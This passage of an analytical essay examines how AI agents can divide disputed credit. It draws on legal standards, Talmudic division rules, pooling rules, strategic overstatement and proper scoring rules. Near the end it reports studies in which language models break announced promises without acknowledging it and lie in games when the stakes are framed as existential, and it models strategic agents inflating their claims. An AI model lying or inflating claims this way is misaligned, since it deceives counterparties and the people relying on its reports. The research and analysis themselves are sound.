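| Division | Absolute error, P = 0.55 | Absolute error, P = 0.9 | Squared error, P = 0.55 | Squared error, P = 0.9 |
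|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional split | 0.495 | 0.18 | 0.2475 | 0.09 |
| Winner-take-all | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Weighted lottery | 0.495 | 0.18 | 0.495 | 0.18 |
| Equal halves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Absolute error and squared error differ in how fast harm grows with the size of a mistake. One loss of 100 units is as bad as ten losses of 10 under absolute error, and as bad as a hundred losses of 10 under squared error. Absolute error suits agents that care only about expected value, while squared error suits an agent that could absorb many small losses but might have to stop work after one large one.

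More generally, if harm grows as the error raised to a power k greater than 1, the best ratio of A's share to the remainder is the odds P/(1 − P) raised to the power 1/(k − 1). At P = 0.9, A should get 98.8 units when k is 1.5, 90 when k is 2, and 75 when k is 3. As k increases, A's share approaches one half, because the largest possible error increasingly determines the expected harm, and an equal split limits that error to 50 units. Whether winner-take-all, a proportional split or equal halves is best therefore depends on how quickly one thinks harm grows with the error.

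The weighted lottery is never the best on either measure. It has the same expected absolute error as the proportional split and twice the squared error. But it suits indivisible items, such as the hour on the cluster, and gives an agent with a 45% claim a 45% chance of getting the item. Courts don't settle cases this way. Sinai and Alberstein (2016), in *Expanding Judicial Discretion*, say that even if two parties agreed to let a court decide by coin toss, the court would not be bound by their agreement, because it is a trustee of the public. Two agents dividing a bounty have no such public role, although their owners might still want a reason for a loss other than chance.

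### "More likely than not"

Courts have faced the same choice for much longer. In an ordinary civil case, the standard is the preponderance of the evidence, under which the plaintiff wins everything if its story is more likely true than not, and otherwise gets nothing. Kaye (1987), in *Apples and Oranges*, explains this standard by comparing the mistake of finding for a plaintiff whose story is false with the mistake of failing to find for one whose story is true. If both mistakes are equally bad, the court minimises its expected loss by finding for the plaintiff whenever P is above one half. This is the absolute-error calculation with partial awards excluded. If wrongly making a defendant pay were three times as bad as wrongly refusing a plaintiff, the threshold would be 0.75.

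A threshold of one half can leave an item with no owner when three or more agents claim it. If their probabilities are 40%, 30% and 30%, none exceeds one half. *Loser Takes All* examines this problem where a wrongdoer has profited at others' expense and nobody can tell which possible victim the money came from. It proposes restitution according to probability. Kaye (1982), in *The Limits of the Preponderance of the Evidence Standard*, considers the reverse case, in which any of several defendants may have caused an injury but only one did. He argues that the likeliest one should ordinarily pay for all of it, even if its probability is below one half, but that in some cases each should pay according to its probability. If the 40% claimant takes the whole item, the expected amount in the wrong hands is 60 units out of 100, compared with 66 under a proportional split.

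A well-known hypothetical case tests how far courts should rely on probabilities alone. A bus runs a woman down, and her only evidence about whose bus it was is that the Blue Bus Company operates 80% of the buses in town. Many lawyers think she should lose, although 80% is well above the threshold. Kaye replies that she could probably have found better evidence easily, and that her failure to produce any counts against her. If she had a good reason for not producing more, he thinks it is far from clear that she should lose. Agents in a small dispute, by definition, always have a good reason for not producing more evidence.

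The bus case also shows what can go wrong when similar cases recur. Suppose unidentified buses hit many people, and each company causes accidents in proportion to the number of buses it runs. Under the usual standard, the Blue Bus Company would pay for every accident although it caused only 80% of them, and its competitors would pay nothing.

Medical cases can produce the opposite result, with the party at fault never paying. *Probabilistic Tort Law* (Pressman, 2026) describes a patient who already had a 60% chance of dying when a doctor's negligence raised it to 100%. When the patient dies, the family can't show that the negligence was more likely than not the cause, so it recovers nothing under the ordinary rule. Among 100 such patients, the negligence would cause about 40 deaths, and the doctor would pay for none of them.

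In 24 US states, courts can use some version of the loss-of-chance doctrine in such cases. It awards the family a share of the damages equal to the share of the risk that the negligence created. If full damages for the death are $1 million, the family gets $400,000. Across 100 such patients, the doctor pays $40 million, which is the value of the 40 deaths that the negligence caused. Pressman counts Levmore (1990, *Probabilistic Recoveries, Restitution, and Recurring Wrongs*) among the many commentators who think the doctrine is fair and efficient.

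Most of these commentators would limit the doctrine to medical cases where the plaintiff would otherwise get nothing. Pressman would extend it to all injury cases, including those where plaintiffs now recover in full. Two product cases show how much the threshold matters. In one, an intrauterine device raised a woman's risk of disease from 3% to between 3.9% and 5.7%, so the device accounted for 23% to 47% of her final risk. She got nothing. In the other, a vaccine multiplied the risk of a nerve disorder by about 3.4, so it accounted for 71% of the final risk. The plaintiff got full damages. Under Pressman's proposal, both would have received partial damages.

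The strongest argument for the all-or-nothing standard is that it leaves the least money with the wrong party in each individual case. The strongest argument for discounted awards is that they make a defendant's total payments over many cases equal the harm it has caused. Both arguments are correct, so the choice depends on whether accuracy matters more in each case or in each party's total.

Abramowicz (2001), in *A Compromise Approach to Compromise Verdicts*, proposes all-or-nothing verdicts when the probability of liability is very high or very low, and compromises when the evidence is nearly balanced. Comparing squared errors supports this idea. When P is above one half, the squared error of winner-take-all is (1 − P)² higher than that of the proportional split, which is 0.2025 at P = 0.55 but only 0.01 at P = 0.9. Giving the whole item to an agent with a 90% claim therefore adds little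 squared error, and it avoids a transfer of ten units to the other side.

Compromise is also more acceptable when the parties have consented to it. Sinai and Alberstein cite David Hume's observation that arbitrators trusted by both sides commonly divide the difference, while judges who must choose a side often have to take "half arguments for whole ones". They argue that most objections to compromise verdicts apply when a court imposes one on parties who expected a ruling on their rights, and apply much less when the parties asked for a compromise. Since 1992, Israeli law has allowed civil courts to decide by compromise if the parties agree. Agents give this kind of consent when they adopt a rule for splitting disputed items before any dispute arises.

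### Many disputes between the same agents

The argument about repeated cases is especially relevant to agents, which may settle thousands of small disputes with each other. Suppose A and B have 1,000 disputes, each over 100 units, and P is 0.55 and calibrated in every one. A is the rightful owner in about 550 of them, so A should end up with about 55,000 units.

Winner-take-all gives A all 100,000 units, including 45,000 that should have gone to B. The proportional split gives more units to the wrong agent, 49,500, but its errors cancel. In the 450 disputes where B is the owner, A gets 55 units too many, for a total of 24,750. In the 550 disputes where A is the owner, B gets 45 units too many, which is also 24,750. Each agent therefore ends up with the total it should have. Winner-take-all has the smallest average error per dispute but by far the largest error in the agents' totals.

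A weighted lottery also gives A about 55,000 units, with more variation. If the disputes are independent, the difference between what A gets and what it should get will typically be about 2,200 units under the lottery and 1,600 under the proportional split. Both differences are small compared with the total and shrink relative to it as the number of disputes grows. Splitting each disputed claim equally would leave A about 5,000 units short.

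Winner-take-all does much better if each agent is the favourite equally often. If P is 0.55 in half of the disputes and 0.45 in the other half, winner-take-all gives each agent the roughly 50,000 units it should get. It also gives fewer units to the wrong agent than the proportional split does. But often one agent will be the favourite in almost every dispute, for example because it has a better record or usually does more of the work. The other agent would then lose nearly everything, including the items it owned.

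The errors cancel for both sides only if the same agents keep meeting. If A has each dispute with a different agent, the proportional split still gives A the right total, but the opponents that owned the item each receive 45 units instead of 100, and the rest each receive 45 units that belong to A. Winner-take-all would give every opponent nothing, which is right for the 550 that didn't own the item and the worst possible result for the 450 that did.

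Repetition also doesn't correct a bias in P. In the dispute over computing time, for example, a server clock that runs a second fast could favour the same agent in every case. If the combined probability is always 0.05 too high for A, the proportional split gives A about 5,000 units too many over 1,000 disputes. Under winner-take-all, a small bias matters only when it changes which agent is the favourite, and then the whole item goes to the other agent.

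### Uncertain claims and conflicting claims

Rules for dividing things between people with competing claims are much older than probability theory, and some seem to suit the bounty. The best known comes from the Mishna, the early collection of Jewish law on which the Talmud is based. Two people hold a garment, and one claims all of it while the other claims half. The first gets three quarters and the second gets one quarter.

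Aumann (2002), in *Game Theory in the Talmud*, follows the medieval commentator Rashi's explanation. The person who claims half concedes the other half to the other claimant. Only one half is in dispute, so they divide it equally. *Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud* applies the same principle to claims of 80 and 50 on a garment worth 100. The first claimant concedes 20 and the second concedes 50. They divide the remaining 30 equally, which gives the first 65 and the second 35.

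Stated probabilities could be treated as claims of this kind. In the running example, A would claim 70 units and B would claim 60. A would concede 30 and B would concede 40, and they would divide the other 30 equally, giving A 55 units and B 45. The linear pool also gives A 55 units, and the two methods always agree when the two probabilities add up to at least 1.

But the garment principle divides an item according to how much of it each person claims, whereas A's 0.7 is the probability that A owns all 100 units. A owns either all of them or none, so it hasn't conceded any units by stating 0.7, and there are no particular 30 units that both agents believe are B's.

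The original garment case shows how treating probabilities as claims differs from treating them as evidence. Suppose A is certain that the item is its own, and B has no idea and says 0.5. Treating these numbers as claims gives B a quarter of the item. Treated as evidence, B's 0.5 favors neither agent, so the whole item is A's if A's certainty is justified. An agent has a reason to revise its estimate when another reliable agent states a high probability, whereas a claimant has no reason to doubt his own claim just because someone else claims the whole garment.

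The principle was meant for claims that can all be valid even though there isn't enough to satisfy them. Aumann's main example is a man who dies owing three creditors 100, 200 and 300 and leaves too little to pay them all. Each creditor is entitled to the money, so paying the largest first and leaving the others with nothing would be hard to defend. O'Neill (2014), in *Networks of Rights in Conflict*, criticises the common view that when rights seem to conflict, one of them must be a mistake, because that view leads to extreme outcomes in which some parties get nothing. In the bounty dispute, however, one of the two claims is a mistake, so giving everything to the likelier owner can be the right result.

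Comparative fault in injury law also divides a loss for a reason other than uncertainty, which is that both sides were partly at fault. According to *Fairness and Uncertainty in Torts*, this change, dating from the early twentieth century, first allowed plaintiffs to recover something between full damages and nothing. The situation is like two patches that each fixed part of the bug. Comparative fault offers no guidance when only one patch fixed the bug and nobody knows which.

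Aumann also describes a Talmudic case in which the claims depend on an uncertain fact. A man dies without children, and his brother immediately marries the widow. Eight months later she has a boy, who could be the son of either man. The brother, who already had two sons, then dies, and so does the boy's grandfather. The boy says he is the first man's only son and should inherit half the grandfather's estate. The brother's two sons say he is their brother and should share equally with them, which would give him a third. They concede a third to him, he concedes half to them, and they divide the remaining sixth equally. The boy gets five twelfths of the estate.

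Nobody in this case estimates how likely the boy is to be either man's son. If he is the first man's son with probability x, his expected inheritance is x/2 + (1 − x)/3 of the estate. This equals five twelfths when x is one half, so the ruling gives the same result as treating the two stories as equally likely. Strong evidence that raised x to 0.9 would raise his expected inheritance to 48.3%, but the ruling would stay the same.

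The garment principle, applied correctly, splits the bounty equally, because each agent claims all of it and neither concedes any part. The Mishna likewise gives each person half when both claim the whole garment. The probabilities 0.7 and 0.6 don't affect the split.

### When are equal halves good enough?

In the 1960s the legal scholar John Coons argued that courts should sometimes divide a disputed sum equally. According to Sinai and Alberstein, he would have limited this to cases where the evidence is balanced, and he insisted that any other division would then discriminate against one party. Some of his critics asked why courts shouldn't also divide sums 60-40 or 70-30. The proportional split matches Coons's at P = 0.5. But when the evidence slightly favours one side, his proposal gives that side everything, so a small change in the evidence can change a party's share by half the item.

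In *Of Equal Wrongs and Half Rights* (2007), Parchomovsky, Siegelman and Thel defend equal division for disputed windfalls. They define a windfall as a gain or loss that was not worth trying to promote, prevent or allocate beforehand. The extra twenty in the taxi comes close to this, since two passengers would be unlikely to make an agreement about stray bills. The bounty fits less well, because both agents worked for it and the sponsor could easily have specified in advance what happens when two patches are merged.

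The commenter who wanted Yudkowsky and Bostrom to take $10 each was considering only the effort. The error formulas show that, compared with equal halves, the proportional split reduces the expected fraction in the wrong hands by 2(P − 1/2)². Yudkowsky's share of $11.43 corresponds to a P of 0.571, so the proportional split reduced the expected error by about 20 cents. At P = 0.55, the reduction is 0.5% of the disputed amount. On x402, where the average payment is 32 cents, that would be less than a fifth of a cent. Even for software agents, it may not be worth estimating two probabilities to gain so little.

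The benefit grows quickly as P moves away from one half. At P = 0.9, the proportional split reduces the expected error by 32 units out of 100. An equal split also gives 50 units to an agent with a 1% claim, 49 more than a proportional split would. If agents can register claims easily, an equal split will attract claims from agents that had almost nothing to do with the work. An equal split is a reasonable shortcut only when evidence other than the agents' own statements has already shown that both claims are serious.

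## What does an agent gain by overstating its claim?

So far, both agents have stated their true probabilities. Suppose instead that each wants the largest share it can get, and that nobody will ever check who owned the item. A commenter on *How should Eliezer and Nick's extra $20 be split* remarks that if either man in the taxi was lying, no calculation with their numbers would make much sense. That remark is very nearly a theorem for two agents who divide a fixed amount.

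### One agent overstates

In the running example, B honestly claims 0.6, so q is 0.4. A's credence is 0.7, but A can state any number it likes.

| Rule | A states 0.7 | A states 0.99 | A states 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised claims | 53.8 | 62.3 | 62.5 |
| Linear pool | 55.0 | 69.5 | 70.0 |
| Logarithmic pool | 55.5 | 89.0 | 100 |
| Multiplicative pool | 60.9 | 98.5 | 100 |

A gains 8.7 units by claiming certainty under the normalised-claims rule, 15 under the linear pool, 44.5 under the logarithmic pool and 39.1 under the multiplicative pool. B, which has done nothing wrong, loses the same amount each time.

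A false claim does the most damage under the two rules that meet Garrabrant's certainty condition, which gives the whole item to an agent that reports 1. But an agent that knows nothing can also report 1. Under the linear pool, B's report always has half the weight, so A can't get more than (1 + q)/2. Under the normalised-claims rule, B's claim always counts in the ratio, so A can't do better than 1 to 0.6.

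Forbidding reports above 0.99 helps little, because the logarithmic and multiplicative pools work with odds. Raising a report by 29 points, from 0.7 to 0.99, raises the odds from 7 to 3 up to 99 to 1, which amounts to claiming evidence 42 times as strong. A cap of 0.9 would limit A to 71 units under the logarithmic pool and 86 under the multiplicative pool, but it would also stop an honest agent with a 99% claim from reporting 0.99.

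A's share depends only on what A and B state, not on A's credence, so the table would be the same if A thought it had only a 1% chance of being the owner. Suppose A had almost nothing to do with the patch, both agents know this, and B honestly claims 0.99. If A also claims 0.99, all four rules give A 50 units.

### Both agents overstate

Under each of the four rules, a higher claim brings a larger share whenever the other agent reports anything short of certainty. Each agent therefore does best to make the highest claim allowed, whatever it expects the other to do. With a cap of 0.99, p is 0.99 and q is 0.01, and every rule gives each agent 50 units. The normalised-claims rule divides the item in the ratio 0.99 to 0.99, the linear pool averages 0.99 and 0.01, and in the other two pools the odds of 99 to 1 and 1 to 99 cancel. Without a cap, two claims of certainty also lead to an equal split,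 provided that the logarithmic and multiplicative pools return 0.5 by convention.

Other formulas that always reward a higher claim do no better. Both agents will make the highest claim, and a formula that treats them alike must then give them equal shares. Every agent states the same number whether its credence is 0.01 or 0.99, so the numbers carry no information, and the agents could have split the item equally without stating any.

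Under the equal split, A gets between 3.8 and 10.9 units less than under honest reporting, depending on the rule, and B gets that much more. A would prefer that both report honestly, but B has no reason to agree. In general, the agent with the stronger claim loses when both overstate. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would be better off if neither acted selfishly.

Correcting for a base rate can make the result worse than an equal split if both agents overstate. With the earlier base rate of 80% for A, honest agents using the multiplicative pool divide the product of their odds by 4. If both agents overstate, their reports no longer contain the base rate, and the product is 1. Dividing by 4 then gives odds of 1 to 4, so A gets 20 units although it is the owner 80% of the time.

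### No truthful rule can use the reports

A rule is truthful if no agent can expect to gain by misreporting, whatever the other agent reports. An elementary argument shows that any rule that always allocates exactly the whole item can be truthful only if the split doesn't depend on either report.

If A got a larger share for stating 0.9 than for stating 0.7, with B's report fixed, A would gain by stating 0.9 even when its credence was 0.7. If 0.7 brought the larger share, A would gain by understating a credence of 0.9, so a truthful rule must give A the same share for both reports. This holds for any two reports by A and any report by B, so A's share can depend only on B's report. By the same reasoning, B's share can depend only on A's report.

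If only B's report changes, B's share stays the same, because it depends only on A's report. The two shares add up to the whole item, so A's share stays the same too. The division is therefore constant, whatever the agents report.

The argument assumes that the division depends only on the reports, that each agent cares only about its own expected share, and that an agent with any credence might face any report from the other. It also covers lotteries, with expected shares in place of actual ones. The constant division can be unequal, because the agents can base it on anything they knew beforehand. For example, an 80% base rate could give A 80 units in every dispute.

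*Sharing a Reward Based on Peer Evaluations* (Carvalho and Larson, 2010) describes a mechanism in which each agent distributes a fixed number of points among the other members of a group, and a reward is divided in proportion to the points each member receives. An agent can't change its own share through the points it gives, so it gains nothing by lying. The shares always add up to the whole reward. With two agents, each must give all its points to the other, so each gets half the reward.

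### Could a designer decode the exaggeration?

Truthfulness is a strict requirement because honesty must be an agent's best policy whatever the other agent reports. A designer might accept a weaker requirement. Perhaps agents would exaggerate predictably, reporting 0.9 when their credence is 0.7 and 0.95 when it is 0.8, and the rule could recover their credences from their reports. This pattern would be stable only if it were an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent could expect to do better by changing how it reports while the other keeps reporting the same way.

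A second argument limits what any equilibrium can achieve. If the rule always awards the whole item, the game is constant-sum, because every unit A gains is a unit B loses. If there are also only finitely many possible reports, such as whole percentages, the minimax theorem from game theory guarantees that the game has a value v. This means that A can choose its reports, possibly at random, so that its expected share is at least v whatever B does, and B can likewise secure at least 1 − v. Under the four rules, v is one half, and each agent secures it by making the highest claim.

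Evidence about ownership doesn't change which reports A can make or what it gets for them. A can therefore secure v whether its evidence is strong or weak, so in equilibrium it never expects less. Likewise, B never expects less than 1 − v. If the agents share a common prior, their expected shares, each averaged over all the evidence that agent might have, must add up to one item, because the rule hands out exactly one. B's average is at least 1 − v, so A's is at most v. Since A never expects less than v, it must expect exactly v whatever its evidence.

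No equilibrium can give A a different expected share depending on its credence, however elaborate the rule or the exaggeration. A correct proportional split would have to do this, because A would expect 70 units with a credence of 0.7 and 20 with a credence of 0.2. The result also holds if the agents exchange arguments, logs or several rounds of numbers, as long as an agent can send any message regardless of what it knows.

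Neyman's example of two random bits shows a gap in the equilibrium argument. Suppose that A knows one bit, B knows the other, and the item is A's if the bits differ. Each agent reports its bit, and A gets the item if the reports differ. If B reports honestly, A has a 50% chance of getting the item whatever it reports, so it has no reason to lie, and the same is true of B. When both report honestly, the item always goes to its owner. This works because neither agent's evidence alone favours either of them, whereas in the patch dispute A's evidence favours A. The rule is also fragile, because an agent that learned the other's bit in advance could always get the item.

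Without a common prior, both agents can expect to beat the value of the game. Two agents from different developers might each believe that the other is naive and expect 60 units out of 100. At least one of them will get less than it expected, on average.

Repetition doesn't help by itself either. If A and B settle 1,000 disputes and care only about their total units, the whole series is a single constant-sum game and the same argument applies. Repetition can help if their future dealings create value for both, because an agent that thinks it was cheated can then stop dealing, which destroys some of that value.

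### What the proofs leave open

Each solution requires dropping an assumption. If someone sometimes checks who owned the item, the payments can depend on the answer as well as on the reports. The payment A expects from a report then depends on A's credence, so a scored bet can reward honesty. Evidence that an agent can't forge also helps. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) contrasts work on cheap talk, where people can state anything without penalty, with work on verifiable disclosure, where they can withhold information but can't lie. A merge record signed by a server is closer to disclosure, while a timestamp that an agent types in itself is cheap talk. A rule that awards the computing hour to whichever agent states the earlier time therefore only encourages agents to state earlier times.

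A third party helps because it can receive whatever a truthful rule takes from the other two, and its opinion can affect their shares. *Impartial division of a dollar* (De Clippel, Moulin and Tideman, 2008) studies rules under which each agent reports only what the others deserve relative to one another. The model needs at least three agents. With three, only one rule keeps each agent's report from affecting its own share and follows the reports when they all agree. That rule distributes the whole dollar only if the reports are consistent. With four or more agents, many such rules always distribute the whole dollar.

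Two agents can manage without a third party if the total can vary. A sponsor could pay each agent according to what the other says about it. If B says the item is A's with probability 0.4, A gets 40 units. If A says it is B's with probability 0.3, B gets 30. Neither can raise its own payment, but the sponsor keeps 30 units that belong to one of them. In the taxi, Yudkowsky would get $17 and Bostrom $16, and somebody would have to add $13 to the original $20. The missing or extra amount is always the disagreement p − q multiplied by the value of the item. This arrangement also gives the agents no positive reason to be honest. Carvalho and Larson acknowledge the same weakness in their own mechanism, which they call extremely susceptible to collusion. Here, two colluding agents could each declare that the item is certainly the other's and together collect 200 units.

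The remaining possibility is that the agents care about honesty itself.

### How much must an agent dislike lying?

When each agent's share of the credit depends only on the other's report, lying gains it nothing, so even the slightest preference for honesty is enough. When an agent's own report affects its share, that preference has to outweigh the gain from lying. An agent's dislike of a lie can be measured as the credit it would give up to avoid telling it. The table shows how much dislike would keep A honest in the running example if B is honest too. The middle column assumes that A dislikes all lies equally, and the last column that A's dislike grows in proportion to the size of the lie.

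| Rule | Same dislike for any lie | Dislike per percentage point of overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised claims | 8.7 units | 0.36 units |
| Linear pool | 15.0 units | 0.50 units |
| Logarithmic pool | 44.5 units | 1.48 units |
| Multiplicative pool | 39.1 units | 1.30 units |

If agents dislike small and large lies equally, those with weaker claims can end up with more than those with stronger ones. Under the linear pool, an agent that overstates its claim to 1 gains half the distance between its credence and 1, so agents with the weakest claims gain the most by lying. Suppose all agents would give up 20 units to avoid lying. Agents with credences above 0.6 then tell the truth, because lying would gain them less than 20 units, while agents with credences below 0.6 claim certainty. Against an honest B that states 0.6, an A with a credence of 0.7 gets 55 units and an A with a credence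 of 0.5 gets 70.

The average payment on x402 is 32 cents, and 15% of that is about 5 cents. With so little to gain, even a weak dislike of lying could keep an agent honest if it weighs each dispute separately. But if its developer chooses a reporting policy once for 100,000 disputes, the agent has 100,000 times as much to gain.

People who dislike lying may mind a large exaggeration much more than a small one. Kartik's model assumes that each further step away from the truth costs more than the last. A simple version sets the cost at k times the square of the overstatement. Under the linear pool with 100 units at stake, an agent then overstates its claim by 25/k. If k is 500, A states 0.75 instead of 0.70. Limiting the overstatement to one percentage point requires a k of 2,500, and no finite k removes it.

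If B dislikes lying as much as A does, it also overstates its claim by five points, and the two exaggerations cancel. A states 0.75, B states 0.65, and the linear pool still gives A 55 units. The exaggerations don't cancel if one agent dislikes lying more than the other. With A's k at 250 and B's at 500, A overstates by ten points and B by five, which moves 2.5 units from B to A. They also don't cancel when one agent's credence is near the top of the scale, because an agent with a credence of 0.98 can overstate by at most two points.

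The top of the scale causes a similar problem in Kartik's model, where an informed sender makes a claim to a receiver, who then makes a decision. The sender wants to seem a higher type than it is but faces a penalty for lying. Almost every sender exaggerates, and the receiver allows for it. Each sender has to exaggerate to distinguish itself from those below, until there are no higher claims left to make. Kartik proves that the highest types therefore all make the top claim, however large the penalty. As the penalty grows without limit, reports approach the truth. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, show that if claims have no upper limit, senders can exaggerate enough for a sophisticated receiver to tell all of them apart. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so senders are hardest to tell apart when they make strong claims.

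Kartik lists possible sources of these costs, including the risk of a penalty after an audit, the effort of fabricating records, and the aversion to lying that people show in experiments. An AI agent's aversion would have to come from training, and it could only prevent lies that the agent recognises as lies. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) studies language models that announce what they will do in a game and then choose an action. It finds that most of the models usually break their promises without noting in their written reasoning that they are doing so.

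### Honest agents among strategic ones

Agents that meet in a market may differ greatly in honesty. *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad and Rohban, 2026) had language models play twenty questions and tested whether they would avoid losing by denying the object they had chosen. With the stakes framed as existential, one model lied in 42% of cases and another in 27%, while GPT-4o never did.

An honest agent does badly against one that always makes the highest claim. If A honestly states 0.7 and B states 0.99, A gets 41.4 units under the normalised-claims rule, 35.5 under the linear pool, 13.3 under the logarithmic pool and 2.3 under the multiplicative pool.

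A large population might use the linear pool without a cap, where some agents are honest and the rest are strategic, always claiming certainty. An agent's chance of being the owner is 50% on average. When two agents of the same type meet, each gets an average of 50 units. When an honest agent meets a strategic one, the honest agent gets an average of 25 units and the strategic one gets 75.

| Honest agents in the population | Average share of an honest agent | Average share of a strategic agent |
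|---|---|---|
| 90% | 47.5 | 72.5 |
| 50% | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 10% | 27.5 | 52.5 |

Strategic agents earn 25 units more per dispute than honest agents, whatever the proportion of each. If developers copy the agents that earn the most, honest agents will become rarer, and nothing in the rule will slow their decline.

Adjusting for the average exaggeration protects honest agents only partly. Suppose the rule lowers every claim by ten points because agents typically add that much. B raises its claim from 0.6 to 0.7, and the rule brings it back to 0.6. A honestly states 0.7, but the rule lowers this to 0.6 too, so A gets 50 units instead of 55. Kartik describes the same problem, in which a receiver who expects exaggeration takes a truthful sender for a lower type than it is.

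Credulous agents lose even more. In the model of Kartik and colleagues, sophisticated receivers work out the truth from an inflated message, while naive ones take it literally and act on false beliefs. This can happen in a dispute if B hears A's number before stating its own. Suppose A states 0.99 and B treats this as honest, independent evidence. B's odds that the item is A's rise from 2:3 to 66:1, so B states a probability of 0.985. Even the linear pool, which normally limits what A can gain, then gives A 98.8 units. Agents should therefore submit their numbers simultaneously.

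### Agents that want the right answer

Some agents may care about the estimate and not about their share. Two agents that belong to the same company, for example, may gain nothing from winning credit but still want its records to show which of them fixed the bug. If each treats the other's number as evidence, they want the same result and have no reason to mislead each other. But they may still exaggerate if each trusts its own judgement more than the other's.

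*Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi, 2024) analyses a group that invests its common wealth on the basis of a linear pool of its members' probabilities. The members have the same attitude to risk and all want the wealth to grow, but they disagree about the probabilities and don't change their minds after hearing one another. Each member therefore wants the pooled probability to equal its own.

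In the running example, A wants the average to be 0.7. If B honestly states 0.4, A can get this average by stating 1. B wants the average to be 0.4, so it responds by stating 0, which brings the average down to 0.5, the closest it can get. Neither agent can now move the average closer to what it wants. The linear pool therefore leads to extreme reports even though neither agent is trying to win anything.

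These reports still carry some information. Suppose A believes 0.7 and B believes 0.9. B states 1, and A states 0.4 to pull the average back to 0.7. Chambers and colleagues show that with two agents the pooled result is always the median of their true probabilities and 0.5. The result is therefore 0.5 when the agents disagree about who the more likely owner is, and whichever of their probabilities is closer to 0.5 when they agree.

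A rule can take that median directly, so that agents have no reason to exaggerate. In the running example, the median of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.5 is 0.5. A would like a higher result, but raising its report to 1 leaves the median at 0.5, and lowering it either changes nothing or moves the result further from 0.7. B can't gain by misreporting either. If the rule used the mean instead, agents could gain by exaggerating, because every change in a report moves the mean.

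Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, proved that medians are essentially the only rules of this kind. He assumed that each agent has a favourite point on a line and likes a result less the further it lies from that point in either direction. If a rule uses only these favourite points, gives no agent a reason to misreport, is efficient, and treats the agents alike, it must take the median of their reports and some fixed numbers. There is one fewer fixed number than there are agents, so two agents have one, which need not be one half. With the 80% base rate as the fixed number, the median in the running example is 0.7.

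Laraki and Varloot (2021), in *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, apply Moulin's result to forecasts for which nobody can sensibly pay the experts according to what happens, such as the risk of a volcanic eruption. They point out that without the restriction on preferences, if experts could rank the possible results in any order, the only truthful rules would be dictatorial, meaning they always follow the same expert.

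The median protects the estimate from exaggeration, but it also prevents synergy, even when the agents want the right answer. For the chick sexers, who reported 0.7 and 0.9, the median of those numbers and one half is only 0.7, even if the two people are responding to different cues and the multiplicative pool's 0.955 is right.

When agents keep what they win, the median is truthful only in a trivial sense, because each agent honestly reports the result it prefers. A prefers 1 and B prefers 0, whatever they believe about the patch. The median of 1, 0 and one half is one half, so each agent gets 50 units.

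## Can a scored bet make honest reports pay?

Suppose the sponsor removes one of the two patches for unrelated reasons a few weeks after A and B settle, and the old bug comes back. Everyone then knows whose patch fixed it. If the agents expect to learn the truth this way, their payments can depend on it, and neither impossibility argument applies.

If the truth always came out, the agents could wait for it and give the 100 units to the owner, without stating any probabilities. This easy case is still worth working through because similar payments can keep agents honest when checks are rare or costly.

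### Proper scoring rules

Under a proper scoring rule, an agent expects its best score when it states its credence. The proof for the Brier score is short. Let A's credence be p and its report r. If the item is A's, the score is (1 − r)², and if it is B's, the score is r². A therefore expects a score of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term depends only on A's uncertainty, so A's report can't change it. The first term is zero only when r equals p, so an honest report gives the lowest (best) expected score. With a credence of 0.7, A expects a score of 0.21 if it states 0.7, 0.25 if it states 0.9, and 0.30 if it states 1.

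The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what happened, and here higher is better. A's expected score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope in r is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above p, so the expected score peaks at r = p.

*Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012) gives a general recipe that goes back to Leonard Savage in 1971. On a graph with an agent's credence on the horizontal axis and its expected payment on the vertical axis, each report has a straight line, because the expected payment is a weighted average of two fixed amounts. The recipe starts with a curve that bends upward and gives each report the line that touches the curve at that point. An honest agent's expected payment is then on the curve, while any other report gives it a payment below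 the curve at its actual credence. Every smooth curve of this shape gives a proper scoring rule, and a misreport lowers the expected payment more where the curve bends more sharply.

The Brier score's curve bends equally everywhere, while the logarithmic score's bends more and more sharply toward 0 and 1, so strong claims score very differently under the two rules. The table gives A's penalty when the item turns out to be B's.

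| A's stated probability | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 1 |
| Logarithmic penalty | 1.20 | 2.30 | 4.61 | 6.91 | unlimited |

An agent with a credence of 0.99 that rounds its report up to 1 adds only 0.0001 to its expected Brier penalty. Under the logarithmic score, the same rounding makes its expected penalty infinite. Chun and Shachter note that the logarithmic score is less attractive for payments because it has no lower limit, and they propose a version that bounds it by adding a small constant to each probability. Two agents with 100 units between them can't pay an unlimited penalty, so the Brier score is the more natural choice for a small dispute. Its insensitivity near 0 and 1 rarely matters when only 100 units are at stake.

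### Why a fine on top of the split is not enough

One tempting design keeps the linear pool and fines each agent for inaccuracy. The agents divide the item according to their reports, and when the truth comes out, each pays k units multiplied by its Brier score. If A reports r, it expects to end up with

V(r + q)/2 − k[(r − p)² + p(1 − p)].

Each small increase in r raises A's share at a rate of V/2 and raises its expected fine at a rate of 2k(r − p). A does best where the two rates are equal, at

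r = p + V/(4k).

With V and k both at 100, A states 0.95 instead of 0.7. A's total payment is not proper, even though the Brier score is, because the split pays A a bonus for every point of overstatement. Under any smooth proper scoring rule, a slight misstatement barely lowers an agent's expected score, so even a small bonus makes some overstatement worthwhile.

Reducing the overstatement to 0.05 requires a k of 500. Even a fully honest A would then expect a fine of 105 units, which is more than the item is worth. A would refuse to take part unless someone refunded most of the money.

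A designer could instead subtract V/(4k) from every report, since the bias is the same for every credence, but this works only for reports below the maximum of 1. With k at 100, all agents with credences above 0.75 report 1, so nobody can tell them apart. The other pools are worse because their shares rise faster near the top of the scale. Under either the logarithmic or the multiplicative pool, a k of 100 doesn't stop A from claiming certainty. Awarding the whole item to the likelier owner would instead distort reports around the threshold.

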